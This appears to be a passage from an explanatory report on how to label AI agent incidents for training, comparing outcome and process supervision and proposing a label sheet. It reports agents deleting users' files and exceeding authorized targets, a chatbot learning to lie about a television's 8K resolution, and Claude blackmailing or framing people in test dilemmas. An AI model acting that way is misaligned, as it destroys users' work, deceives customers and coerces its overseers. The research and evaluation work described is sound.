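This reward doesn't depend on luck the way a post-incident label can. If the model wiped out the user's edits, it lost the reward, whether the edits contained a week's work or a stray space. OpenAI also didn't need a reviewer to decide whether the model should have known better. But the reward covers only one kind of mistake, and it is accurate only if keeping the edits is always right.

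Scores on OpenAI's test of whether models avoid destructive actions rose gradually from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex, then jumped to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI. Because the test also measures whether a model preserves a user's changes, it can't show how well the training works in unfamiliar situations.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of OpenAI's internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the model tended to assume actions were allowed unless users had "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" them. Banning each destructive command after an accident doesn't fix this tendency, because the model will still tend to assume that any command not yet banned is allowed.

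GPT-5.6 was also the model that deleted home directories in what OpenAI called an honest mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that this happened in a handful of cases in which the model had unrestricted access, and that OpenAI was adding safeguards. A secondhand summary by 0dev lists new instructions, stricter checks on deletion commands and additional safety training. It makes sense that OpenAI called the error honest and still tried to make it harder to repeat.

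OpenAI used an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as the basis for an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The evaluation scores what the model does, whether or not it causes harm. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, which is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond this one test.

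### Rewarding the result or the steps

Outcome supervision rewards an agent for how a task ends, and process supervision rewards it for the steps it takes. In the deletion example, outcome supervision penalizes 30 deletions, including ten that were reasonable. Process supervision would penalize all 1,000 unchecked deletions and none of the checked ones, so the agent would learn much faster to run the check.

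But process supervision works only if the reviewer knows which steps are worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer decides after a disaster that an engineer should trace every volume before an agent deletes it, at a cost of $400 per volume. Across the 10,000 checked deletions, this step would cost $4 million and prevent at most ten losses, worth $2 million in total. If training rewarded the step, the agent would learn the reviewer's hindsight bias as reliably as a sensible rule. Reviewers could catch this mistake by using outcome rates to measure how little the extra step had prevented.

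A limited search found no experiment that compared process and outcome supervision for destructive actions by agents. The closest evidence comes from two studies of other behavior, one of which strongly supports using outcomes.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback about their advice. The chatbot could see all the details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Ordinary training, in which the rater judges the advice right after the conversation, rewarded the chatbot for making customers optimistic. It learned to claim falsely that a television had the 8K resolution a customer needed.

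RLHS simulates what happens next before collecting the rating. The customer buys the television and finds out whether it has 8K. Formally, an ordinary rating depends on the value the customer expects, which the chatbot can inflate by changing the customer's beliefs. The RLHS rating depends on an outcome generated by a separate model of the world. The chatbot's claims can't influence that outcome if the conversation isn't part of the model's input. For most of the training, a language model played both the customer and the rater.

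Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying something suitable scored up to 1, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
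| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so the better chatbot couldn't be identified from immediate ratings. Hindsight helped because the chatbot had more information than the rater, and Baron and Hershey considered outcomes fair evidence under that condition. Luck also played little part, since the chatbot already had information on whether the television had 8K. Finally, the raters saw the outcomes of both good and bad advice, not only the purchases that customers complained about.

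The case for hindsight is much weaker when a reviewer has the agent's full log and the result depended on facts the agent didn't know. But a company could adapt the method by showing reviewers several possible endings in proportion to their probability, for example 999 endings in which the volume was empty for each one in which it held live data. That would let outcomes inform the label without giving the actual outcome too much weight. Nobody seems to have tried this with agent logs, and it requires a good estimate of the probabilities.

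*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may learn little from a correct verdict alone. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

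When the examples also included the AI's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of examples in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases. The quality of these answers mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to better match Anthropic's written principles.

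Training on cases like those in the test also failed to reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which put the model in different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A company that trains its agent on an incident and then tests it on the same incident has the same problem, so it should reserve some incidents for testing only.

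These experiments involve deliberate wrongdoing, so the numbers may not carry over to careless deletions. But the experiments suggest that a label should include a reason that applies to other cases. An agent can learn more from "didn't check who was using something before destroying it" than from "deleted the wrong volume", because the first also applies to files and user accounts. The reason has to be one the agent could have acted on at the time. If it relies on hindsight, the agent may apply that mistaken reason to other cases too.

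What a model learns from a set of examples also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from the same examples if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A company therefore can't predict what a label will teach an agent just by reading the label, and has to test the agent after training.

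### A label sheet

A label sheet can keep the judgment of the decision separate from the record of the harm. Most of the evidence for its steps comes from people judging other people, and nobody has tested the whole procedure on agent logs.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the log just before the action and attach the rules then in force | Good: doctors and insolvency specialists judged decisions less harshly without a bad ending | Someone who knows the outcome has to choose where to cut |
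| Mix in near misses and uneventful runs, and record how many of each the company sampled | The arithmetic shows that this recovers the harm rates; its value for hiding which runs are incidents is untested on agents | Most of the review time |
| Estimate the risk without knowing the outcome | Good for hiding the outcome; an accurate error rate also reduces hindsight bias but not all outcome bias | An audit to find the error rate |
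| Judge whether the action was reasonable, and cite a warning or an available check | Indirect: judges with detailed rules resisted hindsight, but jurors in patent cases did not | A few minutes to a few hours per log |
| Save both answers, then reveal the outcome and record the harm separately | Indirect: people who estimated the risk first were still influenced by the outcome, so the first answer is worth keeping | Very little |

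The company should record the type of action and the checks the agent ran for every log, because it needs both to calculate harm rates. It should also include actions that a guard blocked, since the agent still chose them. For near misses that nobody noticed, it can invite anonymous reports from employees. Trout and colleagues recommend a national database of this kind for AI, modeled on NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents.

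Here is how two deletions from the example might look on the sheet:

| | Checked, database lost | Unchecked, volume empty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk at the time | Very low | About 2% |
| Reasonable? | Yes: the command listed no machines | No: skipped a one-second check |
| Harm | Severe | None |
| Use in training | Not as a bad example | As a bad example, with the reason |
| Possible new rule | Delay deletions, because the command misses machines that are switched off | Require the check |

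Labeling by harm would have called the first deletion unsafe and the second safe.

The total review time depends mainly on how long each log takes. The 30 incidents and a tenth of the harmless deletions come to 1,127 logs. Zheng and colleagues' annotators spent about 45 hours on 1,750 records, or about a minute and a half each. However, a model had already judged those records, and the annotators had one specific rule to check. The company would need about 29 hours at that pace, but more than 2,200 if each log took two hours.

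Model reviewers are far cheaper. Wang and Gao's reviewers cost between $0.0002 and $0.015 per judgment, so even the most expensive could label all 1,127 logs for about $17. For another $17, the company could run the model again with the endings included and see which verdicts change. People could then review those logs, along with a random sample of the rest in case the model makes the same mistake both times.
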